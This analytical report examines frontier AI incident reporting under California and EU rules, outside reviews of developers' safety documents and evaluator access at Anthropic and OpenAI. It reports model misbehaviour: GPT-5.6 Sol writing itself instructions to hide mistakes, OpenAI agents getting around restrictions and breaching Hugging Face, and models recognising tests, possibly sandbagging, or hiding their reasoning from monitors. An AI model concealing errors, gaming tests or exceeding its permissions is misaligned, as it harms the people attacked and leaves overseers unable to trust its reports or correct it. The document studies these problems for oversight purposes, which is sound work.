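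Monitoring can be slow to catch problems even in a developer's own training runs. OpenAI found that, during training, copies of its model GPT-5.6 Sol had been writing themselves instructions to conceal mistakes. A monitor covering 20% of the samples caught this six weeks later. If it had detected every instance in those samples, it would have had an 89% chance of catching the behaviour within the first ten occurrences. Either the behaviour was very rare at first, or the monitor wasn't checking for it.

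The list of cases depends heavily on who looked for incidents and who published them. Google's models appear in Lemieux and Abouzeid's account only in simulated tests, but the account omits any incident that nobody noticed or disclosed. They warn that it can't show how common such incidents are. A company with good monitoring and a policy of disclosing incidents could easily report the most. As in Dye's model of voluntary disclosure, an outsider can't tell a developer that has no incidents from one that is withholding them.

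### Whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach

It would be natural to assume that the law required OpenAI to report an attack by its own models on another company. Arnold and Llerena examined the definition of a critical safety incident, which is identical in all three states, and concluded that the answer was arguably no. (In July 2026, only California's version was in force.) The definition covers four kinds of event:

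- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model uses deception against its developer to undermine the developer's controls or monitoring.

Nobody was killed or injured in the Hugging Face breach, and the damage was far less than $1 billion, so only deception could make the breach reportable. Deception counts only if it occurs outside a test designed to elicit it and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

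Arnold and Llerena thought the agents may have deceived OpenAI by getting around its restrictions, or may simply have used every means available to finish their task. The breach happened during a test, but OpenAI had designed that test to measure skill at cyberattacks, not deception. The increase in catastrophic risk is the hardest condition to meet because, in their view, an intrusion that caused limited financial harm is far less severe than mass injury or a billion dollars of damage.

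That last point is debatable. The law lists cyberattacks without meaningful human supervision among the ways a model could cause a catastrophe, and here a model had attacked a real company without being told to. One could argue that this demonstrated the kind of risk the law describes, even if the harm was small. Arnold and Llerena were also writing in July, before OpenAI's August technical report gave more detail. But the company would make the initial judgement, and it could defend a decision not to report.

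While training GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI found the model leaving itself instructions to hide mistakes. This is a much clearer case of a model deceiving its developer, but it might not be reportable either, because OpenAI could argue that hiding ordinary mistakes doesn't materially increase the risk of a catastrophe.

The European rules seem to fit the Hugging Face breach better. The Code of Practice lists a serious cybersecurity breach as a separate type of incident, with a five-day reporting deadline and no requirement that anyone be hurt. According to Kwon and Casper, the duty to report also covers models that a developer has never released. The AI Office could still disagree with a developer about whether a breach was serious.

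In California, the public may have learned of OpenAI's role only because OpenAI volunteered it. Arnold and Llerena object that a voluntary system exposes candid companies to more scrutiny than uncooperative ones. They would require developers to report events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, or expose failures of safety or security, even if no one was harmed. They argue that a report should help officials find out whether an event signals greater risk, whereas the current definition requires the developer to decide this before reporting.

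A broader duty could overwhelm a small state office with minor reports and distract a company during an emergency. Arnold and Llerena suggest a brief notice at first and a fuller account once the company has dealt with the problem, with less serious events grouped into periodic reports. They also want agencies to have investigative powers, because SB 53 requires so little that a company could fit it in one paragraph: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use.

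### When the first account is incomplete

Both OpenAI and Anthropic later reported information that materially changed their first accounts. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three cases in which its models had reached real systems during tests. It described them as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (how well a model acts as its developer intends), partly because of the models' stated belief that they were in a simulation. In September, Anthropic reported a fourth case that its first search had missed. It also concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards believing they were in a simulation, which made their stated belief weaker evidence than it had seemed.

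Anthropic had reported too few incidents and described their cause too favourably. Both errors favoured the company, but it found them itself and published them within six weeks. Nothing in the public chronology suggests that it knew in July about the fourth case, so on present evidence the errors are most fairly described as honest.

OpenAI's first account, its announcement of 21 July, is harder to classify. A few days later, Arnold and Llerena listed questions it had left open, including whether the company had seen similar incidents before. The late-May warnings show that it had. Whether leaving them out was a selective omission depends on whether the people who wrote the announcement knew about them. OpenAI published it one day after connecting the agents to the attack, and the writers may not yet have heard from the team that raised the alarm in May.

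The laws treat such corrections differently. Europe's Code requires an update at least every four weeks until an incident is resolved, and a final report covering the root cause and chain of events within 60 days of resolution. Under SB 53, a developer that learns more after its first report "may" file an amended one. The law's good-faith exception protects a statement that was reasonable when the developer made it, but the text doesn't specify whether the developer must correct the statement after learning it was wrong.

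## Studies and outside reviews of AI developers' safety documents

The laws on frontier AI mostly hold developers to documents that they write themselves. Outsiders have begun to check these documents, either by comparing many of them or by examining one closely, sometimes with private evidence from the company. They have found three kinds of fault:

- *Weak argument*: the reader can see the evidence, but it doesn't support the conclusion.
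- *Incomplete disclosure*: the developer left out something the reader needs, which may amount to selective omission.
- *False statement*: the document states something untrue, through either honest error or falsification.

### Framework changes that developers didn't announce

When a developer revises its safety framework, anyone can compare the two versions line by line, but most readers will rely on the developer's own account of the changes, such as a changelog or blog post. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how much these accounts leave out.

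Zhu collected the public frameworks of twelve developers, seven of which had published more than one version, and traced 710 commitments across the twelve pairs of consecutive versions. A commitment is any statement in which a company binds itself to a practice, however loosely. A change is *material* if it alters what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how strongly it binds, what the company will disclose or what a test result leads to. Changing "will" to "may" therefore counts, but rewording a sentence without changing its force doesn't.

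For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the developer's account would learn about it. There were three possible answers:

- *Announced*: the account identifies the change and its direction. Meta used to have a rule of "Do not release" for high-risk models. It changed this to "Deploy with mitigations" and quoted both phrases in its changelog.
- *Partially announced*: the account points to the kind of commitment that changed, but not to what happened to it. Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months. It changed this to at least every twelve months, but its changelog mentions only "adjusting the update cadence".
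- *Silent*: the account doesn't mention the change at all. OpenAI had promised to keep giving outside researchers and governments access for testing. Its next version had only an optional clause on outside evaluation, and none of the twelve items in its changelog covers this.

If A, P and S are the numbers of announced, partially announced and silent changes, and M is their total, there are two versions of the *silent revision rate*:

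- strict rate = (P + S) / M
- lenient rate = S / M

Eight of the twelve pairs came with an account from the developer. Those eight pairs contained 392 material changes, of which developers announced 140 fully, 134 partially and 118 not at all. The strict rate, the share of changes not fully announced, is 64% (252 of 392). The lenient rate, the share not announced at all, is 30% (118 of 392).

These rates leave out both the worst and the best practice. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, which contained 88 material changes. Counting those changes as silent would raise the strict rate to 71%. By contrast, Anthropic publishes a *redline*, a marked-up copy showing every edit, with most of its revisions. Zhu traced one of these revisions and found that the redline marked all five material changes, although Anthropic's written summaries didn't fully identify two of them.

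Anthropic didn't publish a redline for version 3.0, its largest revision. The revision contained 86 material changes, and Anthropic's account of them didn't fully identify 58.

### Whether frameworks are getting weaker

Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. For example, Anthropic committed in its first framework to pause training or delay release if its safety measures fell behind. In version 2.0, it promised instead to "act promptly to reduce interim risk" until the required safeguards were in place. Anthropic didn't list this change in its changelog.

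The 75% figure leaves out 173 entirely new commitments, so it doesn't show that frameworks became weaker overall. If these are included, weakenings make up just under half of all material changes. Zhu also counted a change as a weakening if it made a commitment stronger in one way and weaker in another. Excluding these mixed cases lowers the 75% figure to 70%. Still, a new commitment to publish something may not make up for a lost commitment to pause, so counting commitments doesn't show which version is safer.

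Developers seem to have mentioned weakened and strengthened commitments about equally often, but to have been vaguer about the weakened ones. On the strict measure, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient measure, the figures were 33% and 30%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Google DeepMind used to define one of its danger thresholds as AI progress speeding up substantially, "e.g. 2x", compared with 2020–2024. It removed the number and the dates but announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions. Zhu counts the change as partially announced. For this threshold, the announcement is close to misleading, even if other definitions became more precise.

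Zhu doesn't infer that anyone meant to hide bad news. The people who write changelogs may just be more enthusiastic about new safeguards than old ones.

### How reliable Zhu's figures are

Zhu was the only person who coded the changes. He wrote the rules, settled disputed cases and knew what he was testing for. Claude models did the first round of coding and all the reliability checks, and their developer, Anthropic, is one of the companies in the study. Agreement between several copies of the same model shows that they apply the rules consistently, but they could all be making the same mistakes.

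Two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty commitments. Their strict rates on that sample were 52% and 55%, compared with 58% under Zhu's final codes. But their agreement with him on whether a change was announced, partially announced or silent fell below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. A model from another company would have been a better test of bias towards Anthropic. The results don't obviously favour Anthropic, though. Its two revisions in the sample had strict rates of 56% and 67%, while the other companies' ranged from 48% to 86%.

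When Zhu rechecked the disputed cases, the strict rate fell from 67% to 64%. The lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, because many changes he had coded as silent turned out to be partially announced. The strict rate was lower, at 49%, when he counted whole sections instead of individual commitments.

There is also no comparable figure for other industries, so nobody knows whether 64% is unusually high. Zhu wants the law to require a list of every material change and its direction, because a vague account can satisfy the existing duties to explain revisions.

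Some changes are harder to trace because the old text is no longer available or the version number stayed the same. Developers replaced nine files without changing the version number, and two of the replacements contained material changes. Anthropic has withdrawn three earlier versions of a separate compliance framework, so readers can see the framework's list of changes but can't check it against the old texts.

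### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers much more than safety. Since 2023, a team led from Stanford University has scored AI companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose, which have included the wages they pay for data work. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), covers 13 companies. Klyman joined Google in October 2025, after the team had finalised the scores, and a co-author independently reviewed his work.

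According to aicatnews' *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, companies scored an average of 40 out of 100, with IBM at the top and xAI and Midjourney at the bottom. FoxxeLabs' *Stanford AI Index 2026* (2026), a weak source that misdates the index, puts the previous average at 58. The two averages aren't directly comparable because, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the team added new indicators and made several existing ones harder to satisfy, so companies could have scored lower without disclosing any less. The average in the first edition, in October 2023, was 37, according to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

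The scores may also depend on how much each company cooperated. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists seven companies that submitted their own reports, including OpenAI, Google and Meta. The Stanford team prepared reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, and may have missed information that those companies could have pointed out.

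The index measures how completely companies disclose information but doesn't test whether the disclosures are true, so a company that published a false figure could score better than one that published none.

### What METR could see at Anthropic

METR, a research organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, has had much more access. Between August and October 2025, it reviewed a pilot report in which Anthropic assessed the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 models. Sabotage here means that a model acts on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible.

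METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes what Anthropic shared with METR. METR read the full, unredacted report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review of it, and some of the underlying test data. It also asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions, such as that nobody had trained the model to hide a dangerous ability.

To check the company's answers, METR then asked to interview employees who hadn't seen them. It managed to interview only one before publishing, and found no substantial inconsistencies. It also couldn't directly verify some of Anthropic's technical estimates, such as how much more computing had gone into the newer model.

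One of Anthropic's answers to METR was wrong, or at least overconfident. Claude models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Anthropic partly relies on this text to catch bad intentions. If a company penalises a model for what it writes there, the model may learn to hide its intentions instead of changing them. Anthropic first told METR that such training pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that it might not have been, and revised parts of its report.

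METR agreed that the risk was low and said the evidence was generally presented clearly. Its published review lists three significant issues and nine minor ones. An earlier draft listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, many of which Anthropic addressed before publication. The published review therefore gives a better impression of the report than METR's first reading did, although METR disclosed the earlier numbers.

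### How the redactions worked

Anthropic marked each redaction in the public version of the report, and METR compared the two versions. METR considered what kind of information was missing, whether the stated reason was accurate, whether Anthropic had fairly weighed that reason against the public interest, and whether the missing text affected any of METR's disagreements with Anthropic.

METR accepted the redactions in the pilot report but asked Anthropic to summarise some of the missing information about how its models differed. Anthropic added details to the public version.

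METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers a later report on the model Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic redacted five passages of that report and labelled four of the redactions as protecting intellectual property. METR found that one of these four contained no intellectual property, although it was commercially sensitive. METR thought that publishing all five passages would have done Anthropic some harm and that the public would have learned little more about the risk, but that Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little harm.

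This system lets readers know where text is missing and what an outsider thought of its removal. But it covers only passages that Anthropic wrote into the report and then removed. METR didn't assess whether the report should have included other facts that Anthropic told METR privately.

Anthropic also had some control over METR's text. It could have vetoed publication of the 2026 reviews but didn't, and METR was free to tell people that it was carrying them out. METR reworded one minor point in the sabotage review to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model.

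### A survey of 16 employees

METR agreed that the risk of sabotage from Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, and raised no significant issue with how Anthropic presented the evidence. It was more critical of the argument, because the model might have behaved better in tests because it recognised them as tests, and Anthropic had little evidence of what the model couldn't do.

Anthropic's main evidence on that point was a survey of 16 employees. It asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Anthropic disclosed in the model's system card that three said this was likely and two said it was already possible. It then contacted these five and concluded that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. In the sabotage report, Anthropic wrote that none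 of the 16 believed the model could do this.

In March 2026, METR called that wording somewhat overstated but accepted that all five had changed their answers. Anthropic later told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR's March review had therefore repeated Anthropic's mistake, even though it had asked more than two dozen questions about the report.

The same survey was central to another Anthropic report, on the risk that AI would automate research and development (R&D). According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), published in May, Anthropic had written that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. It would have been accurate to say that 15 participants put the chance below 50% after the follow-up, and one didn't directly answer. Anthropic said this person "was clearly answering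 something different". That may be right, but it doesn't show that the person believed the model fell short of the threshold.

The survey would have been weak evidence even with the correct count, because the lowest answer employees could choose was "<50% chance". If all 16 had thought the chance was 40%, Anthropic would still have received 16 reassuring answers.

Following up only with the five employees whose answers implied danger also biased the result. If two of the other 11 had misread the question, nobody would have found out. The wording may have influenced answers too, because the question was about abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR suggested neutral wording, a larger sample and an answer option for chances below 1%.

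METR also criticised the argument that Anthropic built on the survey. According to METR, progress could speed up dangerously if AI ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction, whereas Anthropic assumed that the risk would stay low as long as AI couldn't fully automate research. METR also objected that Anthropic treated AI research as an early warning for other fields, such as biology, without explaining why automation would become dangerous in AI research first.

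### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the argument

METR still agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. But in its summary of the original review, METR (2026) wrote that it would "likely disagree" if it had to rely only on the evidence in Anthropic's report. It was persuaded by its own tests of the model and by the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated any important field.

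Those months of public use came after Anthropic had released the model, so an overseer deciding on the release in February could not have known how they would turn out. A safety case needs to justify the decision when the company makes it, even if later events show it was sound.

Anthropic's private evidence was better than its published evidence, though not enough to convince METR by itself. The company privately shared details about how staff used the model, the mistakes the model made and whether research was speeding up. Leaving these out made the public report incomplete, but probably made Anthropic's case look weaker than it was rather than making the system look safer.

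METR wrote two versions of the May review because it expected Anthropic to correct its account of the survey. The second leaves out the criticism of the miscount, but METR recommends reading the first.

Anthropic also published unfavourable findings without being asked. In its sabotage report, it disclosed that Opus 4.6 was significantly better than earlier models at secretly completing suspicious side tasks when told to, and called this concerning. Anthropic later told METR that these tests had flaws and that the model probably performed worse than reported, so the report had probably overstated the danger. METR became slightly less worried about this ability, but slightly more worried about unnoticed mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments.

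### Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Barrett and colleagues (2026) had much less access for *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, and worked from public documents. They reviewed a published safety case in which Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by *scheming*, meaning covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or about four person-months in total. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft.

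DeepMind argues that to cause severe harm, a scheming model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans and have a basic understanding of its own situation. In DeepMind's tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell short on these abilities.

The reviewers found that DeepMind had left several important things undefined:

- *Severe harm.* The safety case gives no definition. In another paper, DeepMind described severe harm as significant harm to humanity and left it to society to decide what qualifies. The reviewers replied that the developer must still say what scale of harm its safety case covers.
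- *The system.* It isn't clear whether the claim covers only the model, or also the tools, memory and safeguards around it.
- *Internal deployment.* The safety case covers use inside the company, but doesn't say which teams would use the model or whether this includes the rest of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees.
- *Purpose.* The reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on releasing the model or had written it only as research.
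- *Duration.* DeepMind didn't explain what would make the safety case invalid, although developers are trying to improve some of the abilities that it says the model lacks.

The reviewers also found some important claims unsupported. DeepMind based the need for exceptional stealth partly on a claim that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. It cited threat modelling and examples as evidence, but the reviewers found no formal threat model or worked examples in the paper.

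They offered two counterexamples in which nobody needed unusual stealth to cause large losses. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the United Kingdom alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012, a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital over $460 million in 45 minutes.

The second example falls short of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm. Both examples were also accidents, whereas a scheming model would have to get a deliberately harmful change past review, which may take some skill at deception. But the CrowdStrike case suggests that one change that looks routine can be enough to cause severe harm.

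The reviewers thought DeepMind's tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model did badly on those particular tasks. They thought the tests gave only weak support to the claim that it lacked the same abilities in real use, partly because DeepMind hadn't ruled out that the model was deliberately underperforming.

The reviewers judged the document by the standards for approving a hazardous system, which may be too harsh if DeepMind meant it only as research. One of the reviewers, Robin Bloomfield, had helped develop the review method they used. The reviewers praised DeepMind for publishing its tests and listing weaknesses in its own argument, and described the gaps as typical of the field.

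### Why the reviews found few false statements

This table shows how many issues METR called significant in each review. I moved the miscounted survey answer from disclosure, where METR put it, to the column for inaccurate statements. That column also includes mistakes that METR called minor or that Anthropic reported itself.

| Review | Significant weaknesses in the argument | Significant gaps in disclosure | Inaccurate statements |
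|---|---|---|---|
| METR on the 2025 pilot, after revisions | 2 | 1 | 1 (training pressure) |
| METR on sabotage by Opus 4.6, after revisions | 6 | 0 | 2 (survey count; test of secret side tasks) |
| METR on automated R&D, before revisions | 4 | 0 | 1 (the same survey count) |
| Barrett and colleagues on Gemini 2.5 Pro | Several | Several | None reported |

All three inaccurate statements came from Anthropic. The ones about training pressure and the survey favoured the company, but the one about secret side tasks didn't. Nothing in the reviews shows that anyone at Anthropic meant to deceive. Anthropic supplied the information that exposed all three, although in the first case only after METR asked for details. The survey statement is the hardest to excuse as an honest error, because Anthropic had the original responses when it wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the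 threshold.

The low number of false statements found is weak evidence that the documents are accurate. A careful reader can find a weak argument on the page, but usually needs the company's records to find a false statement. If a document contained ten of each, and a reviewer found eight weak arguments but only one false statement, false statements would look rare even though they were as common as the weak arguments.

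METR was more likely to find mistakes that Anthropic was willing to help it find. It found all three mistakes through information that Anthropic provided and that a less cooperative company could have withheld.

### What METR accepted in return for access

METR tried to work more independently in another project, which began in February 2026 and overlapped with its reviews of Anthropic's reports that year. The project examined the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and private information about how it used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, asked which confidential facts it could publish, and then wrote a public report on all four.

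None of the companies had the right to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. This gave METR more editorial freedom than it had under Anthropic's veto, but the companies kept other ways to limit what the public learned:

- *Silent exit.* A company could leave without explanation at any time before it approved the use of its confidential information. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a fifth company started and then dropped out.
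- *Redactions.* Companies could remove or anonymise their private information. METR disclosed this only if it judged the missing facts highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

METR acknowledged that its work depends on good relationships with AI companies, and that this affected the rules and its later decisions. It objected to redactions only when it thought they were fairly serious. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither well supported nor very relevant to its main findings. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, but it stands by its conclusions.

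These concessions resemble those of an auditor who wants to keep a client, except that METR stands to lose access. Without access, it would have been in much the same position as DeepMind's reviewers, who could find undefined terms but could not check the company's records. An outside reviewer with a legal right to the information would have less reason to be lenient.

For now, even a company that has accepted outside review before can go without it. Anthropic published another risk report in August 2026. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose its board, had the authority to request an external review of that report but had not requested one.

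## Whether the same conditions hold for frontier AI developers

METR later reviewed parts of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. It dates its review of one section to 20 October and of another to 5 November, at least seven weeks after Anthropic published the report. By then, Anthropic and OpenAI had both promised outside reviewers much deeper access, and six companies had agreed with the White House to bring in external auditors.

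The value of these checks depends partly on how far AI developers share the conditions that made reports inaccurate elsewhere. In those cases, the developer knew more than its overseer, reporting bad news could hurt the developer, the checker depended on the developer, progress was hard to measure, or staff were afraid to speak up.

### What outsiders can find out

An AI model is easier to check than a reactor in one respect. It is a set of computer files, so a developer can give several evaluators exact copies, and they can repeat each other's tests. Once a company releases a model, anyone can try it, and researchers and rivals publish what they find. OpenAI says it has supported independent evaluations of early versions of its models since GPT-4.

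Outsiders know much less about how a company uses AI internally than about the products it releases. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that neither California's law nor the European Code of Practice specifies which facts about internal use a developer should disclose. The paper suggests questions about what the models can do, what the company uses them for, which safeguards it has and who is in charge. For example, a developer would state how long its models usually work without human direction and what share of changes to its training system a human expert reviews. A customer may not learn either fact even after months of testing the finished product.

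Outsiders also miss what happened during training. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught problems like the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo hoped to become an embedded evaluator, so it had an interest in this conclusion, but the incident did involve agents that OpenAI was running in its own tests.

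The gap between what developers and their overseers know about a released model's abilities is therefore smaller than the equivalent gap in the nuclear industry, but for internal models it may be as large as it was at Hamaoka.

### What bad news costs

Admitting a safety problem can delay a release while rivals catch up, and it can also bring legal trouble. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the Attorney General, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face breach one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". Even if the lawsuit is justified, other developers will notice that a careful record of incidents can be used as evidence against the company that kept it.

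Frontier models need no licence in the United States, so a worrying report to California's emergency office doesn't automatically stop a release. Developers therefore have one less reason to hide bad news. In the surveys of project managers, those who reported to more powerful executives slanted their reports more. But developers also have little reason to be candid with a weak overseer, and investors, customers and courts can still punish them for bad news.

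AI developers may be more candid about dangerous abilities than about failures of control, such as agents getting around their restrictions, because a dangerous ability can also be a selling point. When OpenAI announced that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached its "high" level of cybersecurity risk, it was also telling customers that the model was very good at cybersecurity. By contrast, a higher danger rating would not help a manufacturer sell an aircraft to an airline.

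### Measuring systems that keep changing

A reactor builder can count finished welds, though it sometimes overcounts. An AI developer has no design that lists everything a finished model will do, so it has to find out by testing. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, noted that AI evaluation still lacked a rigorous science.

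The available measures of progress inside AI companies are crude. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues cite Anthropic's statement that its staff became four times as productive, on average, with its model Mythos Preview. They suggest that companies also report their models' scores on standard research and programming tests, but acknowledge that the best models may already be close to the maximum scores. Once every new model scores near the maximum, these tests can't show how fast the models are improving.

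Audit results also go out of date quickly. The Nimrod's fire hazard stayed in the same place for decades, but if an AI company replaces its main internal model every two months, an annual audit will describe the current model for only two months of the year. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an accurate conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding and withdraw the finding automatically when an assumption no longer holds.

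An AI company may have reasons to describe the same progress differently to different people. Investors want to hear that its models are transforming its research, while a safety regulator would prefer to hear that the dangers of automated research are still remote. At the V.C. Summer nuclear project, Stephen Byrne was pessimistic in a billing dispute and confident elsewhere. With very little effort, an overseer could compare what an AI company tells each audience.

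### Models that recognise a test

A developer may also report a model's behaviour inaccurately because the model behaved differently during testing. Some models can recognise that they are probably being tested, and may then act more cautiously than in ordinary use. According to the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI's system card reported more signs of this awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

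Suppose a model breaks its instructions in 10% of difficult tasks when it treats the task as real, and never when it detects a test. If it detects 80% of tests, it will break its instructions in 2% of all tests (10% of the remaining 20%). The developer will report 2%, believing that figure to be accurate.

If the next model behaves just as badly in real use but recognises 95% of tests, the measured rate falls to 0.5%. The developer will report that misbehaviour has fallen by three-quarters, when only the model's ability to recognise tests has changed. By this report's definitions, this is an honest error. It becomes selective omission if the developer knows that the model often recognises tests and publishes the score without mentioning it.

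A back-check may not expose this error, because a second team that gives an AI model the same test will probably get the same misleading result. In Gujarat, a second team could catch a false reading by sampling the same chimney. The American counties with cleaner air on monitored days are a closer parallel, but some people there presumably knew the readings were misleading, whereas an AI developer may not know that its test results are.

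A model can prepare for tests more easily than for real work, so reviewers can learn more by comparing test results with records of real work. To do this, they need access to the developer's internal records. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic now expects outside evaluators to have the expertise to detect when a test has failed, for example because a model is pretending to be aligned.

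### Whether staff can speak up

AI researchers may be better placed to speak up than the whistleblowers at Hamaoka were. They can often find another job in the industry, many of them already argue about safety in public, and California law protects some of them.

OpenAI is a less encouraging example. It recently fired three safety researchers who had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the ostensible reason was that they had shared information inappropriately while working with outsiders on safety. He takes no position on whether the dismissals were justified. Even if they were, colleagues may become more careful about what they tell the next outside reviewer.

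One of the three, Mikita Balesni, wrote that he had watched auditors negotiate with OpenAI over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why this was necessary, since Sam Altman, the chief executive, had already promised outsiders access like an employee's. He said nobody had a good answer.

### Checkers who need the developer's permission

Not all AI evaluators depend on developers for money. METR's *Featured Research* page states that METR accepts no payment for its work, although companies have given it access to models and computing credits to run them. METR still needs developers' permission to examine their models. Developers also choose who reviews them, which some experts see as a threat to independence, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

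The law does little to settle how much access a reviewer should get. The European Code calls for "appropriate" access, but Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that it doesn't define the term. They add that evaluators often get little time and limited access to models and information, which makes their work less rigorous.

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Altman promised the same for OpenAI on 12 September. Reuters later reported that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. By early December, several reviews had started on very different terms:

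| Review | What the reviewers can see | Control over publication | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | Public summary only; OpenAI could redact it, and reviewers couldn't disclose the redactions | Finished on 11 August; summary published on 22 October |
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk team sees, except customer data, legal advice and model architecture | No veto; Anthropic can require redactions in set categories, and METR can criticise them | Under way since October |
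| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and records | OpenAI may redact confidential material; Apollo can explain the effect | Four-month pilot under way, with its scope in dispute |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models, alignment tests and results | No public results about internal-only models | Six-week assessment agreed in November |

In the pilot review in the first row, METR and Redwood, a non-profit research group, each sent one researcher to look for weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents, and they found several. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report and later told the reviewers that it had fixed the problems affecting its live safeguards. The reviewers hadn't verified the fixes, so the only public evidence of them is OpenAI's own statement.

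### METR inside Anthropic

In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic's staff can discuss most matters with them as freely as with a colleague. Anthropic compares this to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. But METR is there because Anthropic invited it, whereas a bank can't choose its examiners, who get their powers from the law.

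These terms are still clearly better than those of METR's earlier reviews, which Anthropic could have stopped METR from publishing. If METR thinks a redaction hides something important, it can now tell readers so without revealing the missing text.

Most other evaluators at Anthropic get less access and freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August report, and needs Anthropic's approval to publish its review. CNA reports that Anthropic would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards. This gives SecureBio a reason to stay on good terms with the company while it writes the review.

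### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire, whose researchers study the internal workings of AI models. The terms fall well short of Altman's promise. The assessors are there for short pilots and can't read OpenAI's internal messages on Slack, according to thezvi. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can in many cases approve individual team members and choose which staff they speak to. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

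METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although some will be published. Goodfire's work resembles consultancy more than auditing, and OpenAI had reportedly considered buying the company.

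Apollo has the hardest task. It must assess four claims:

- training didn't encourage models to undermine their developer's controls
- strong tests don't provoke them into doing so
- they haven't tried it while working inside OpenAI
- monitoring would reveal the reasoning behind such an attempt.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the company's right to explain the limits of its work publicly an essential part of the agreement. In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, used that freedom to complain that OpenAI was treating the whole scope of the assessment as part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. He said the assessors had access to OpenAI's largest training run so far, transcripts, monitors and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more.

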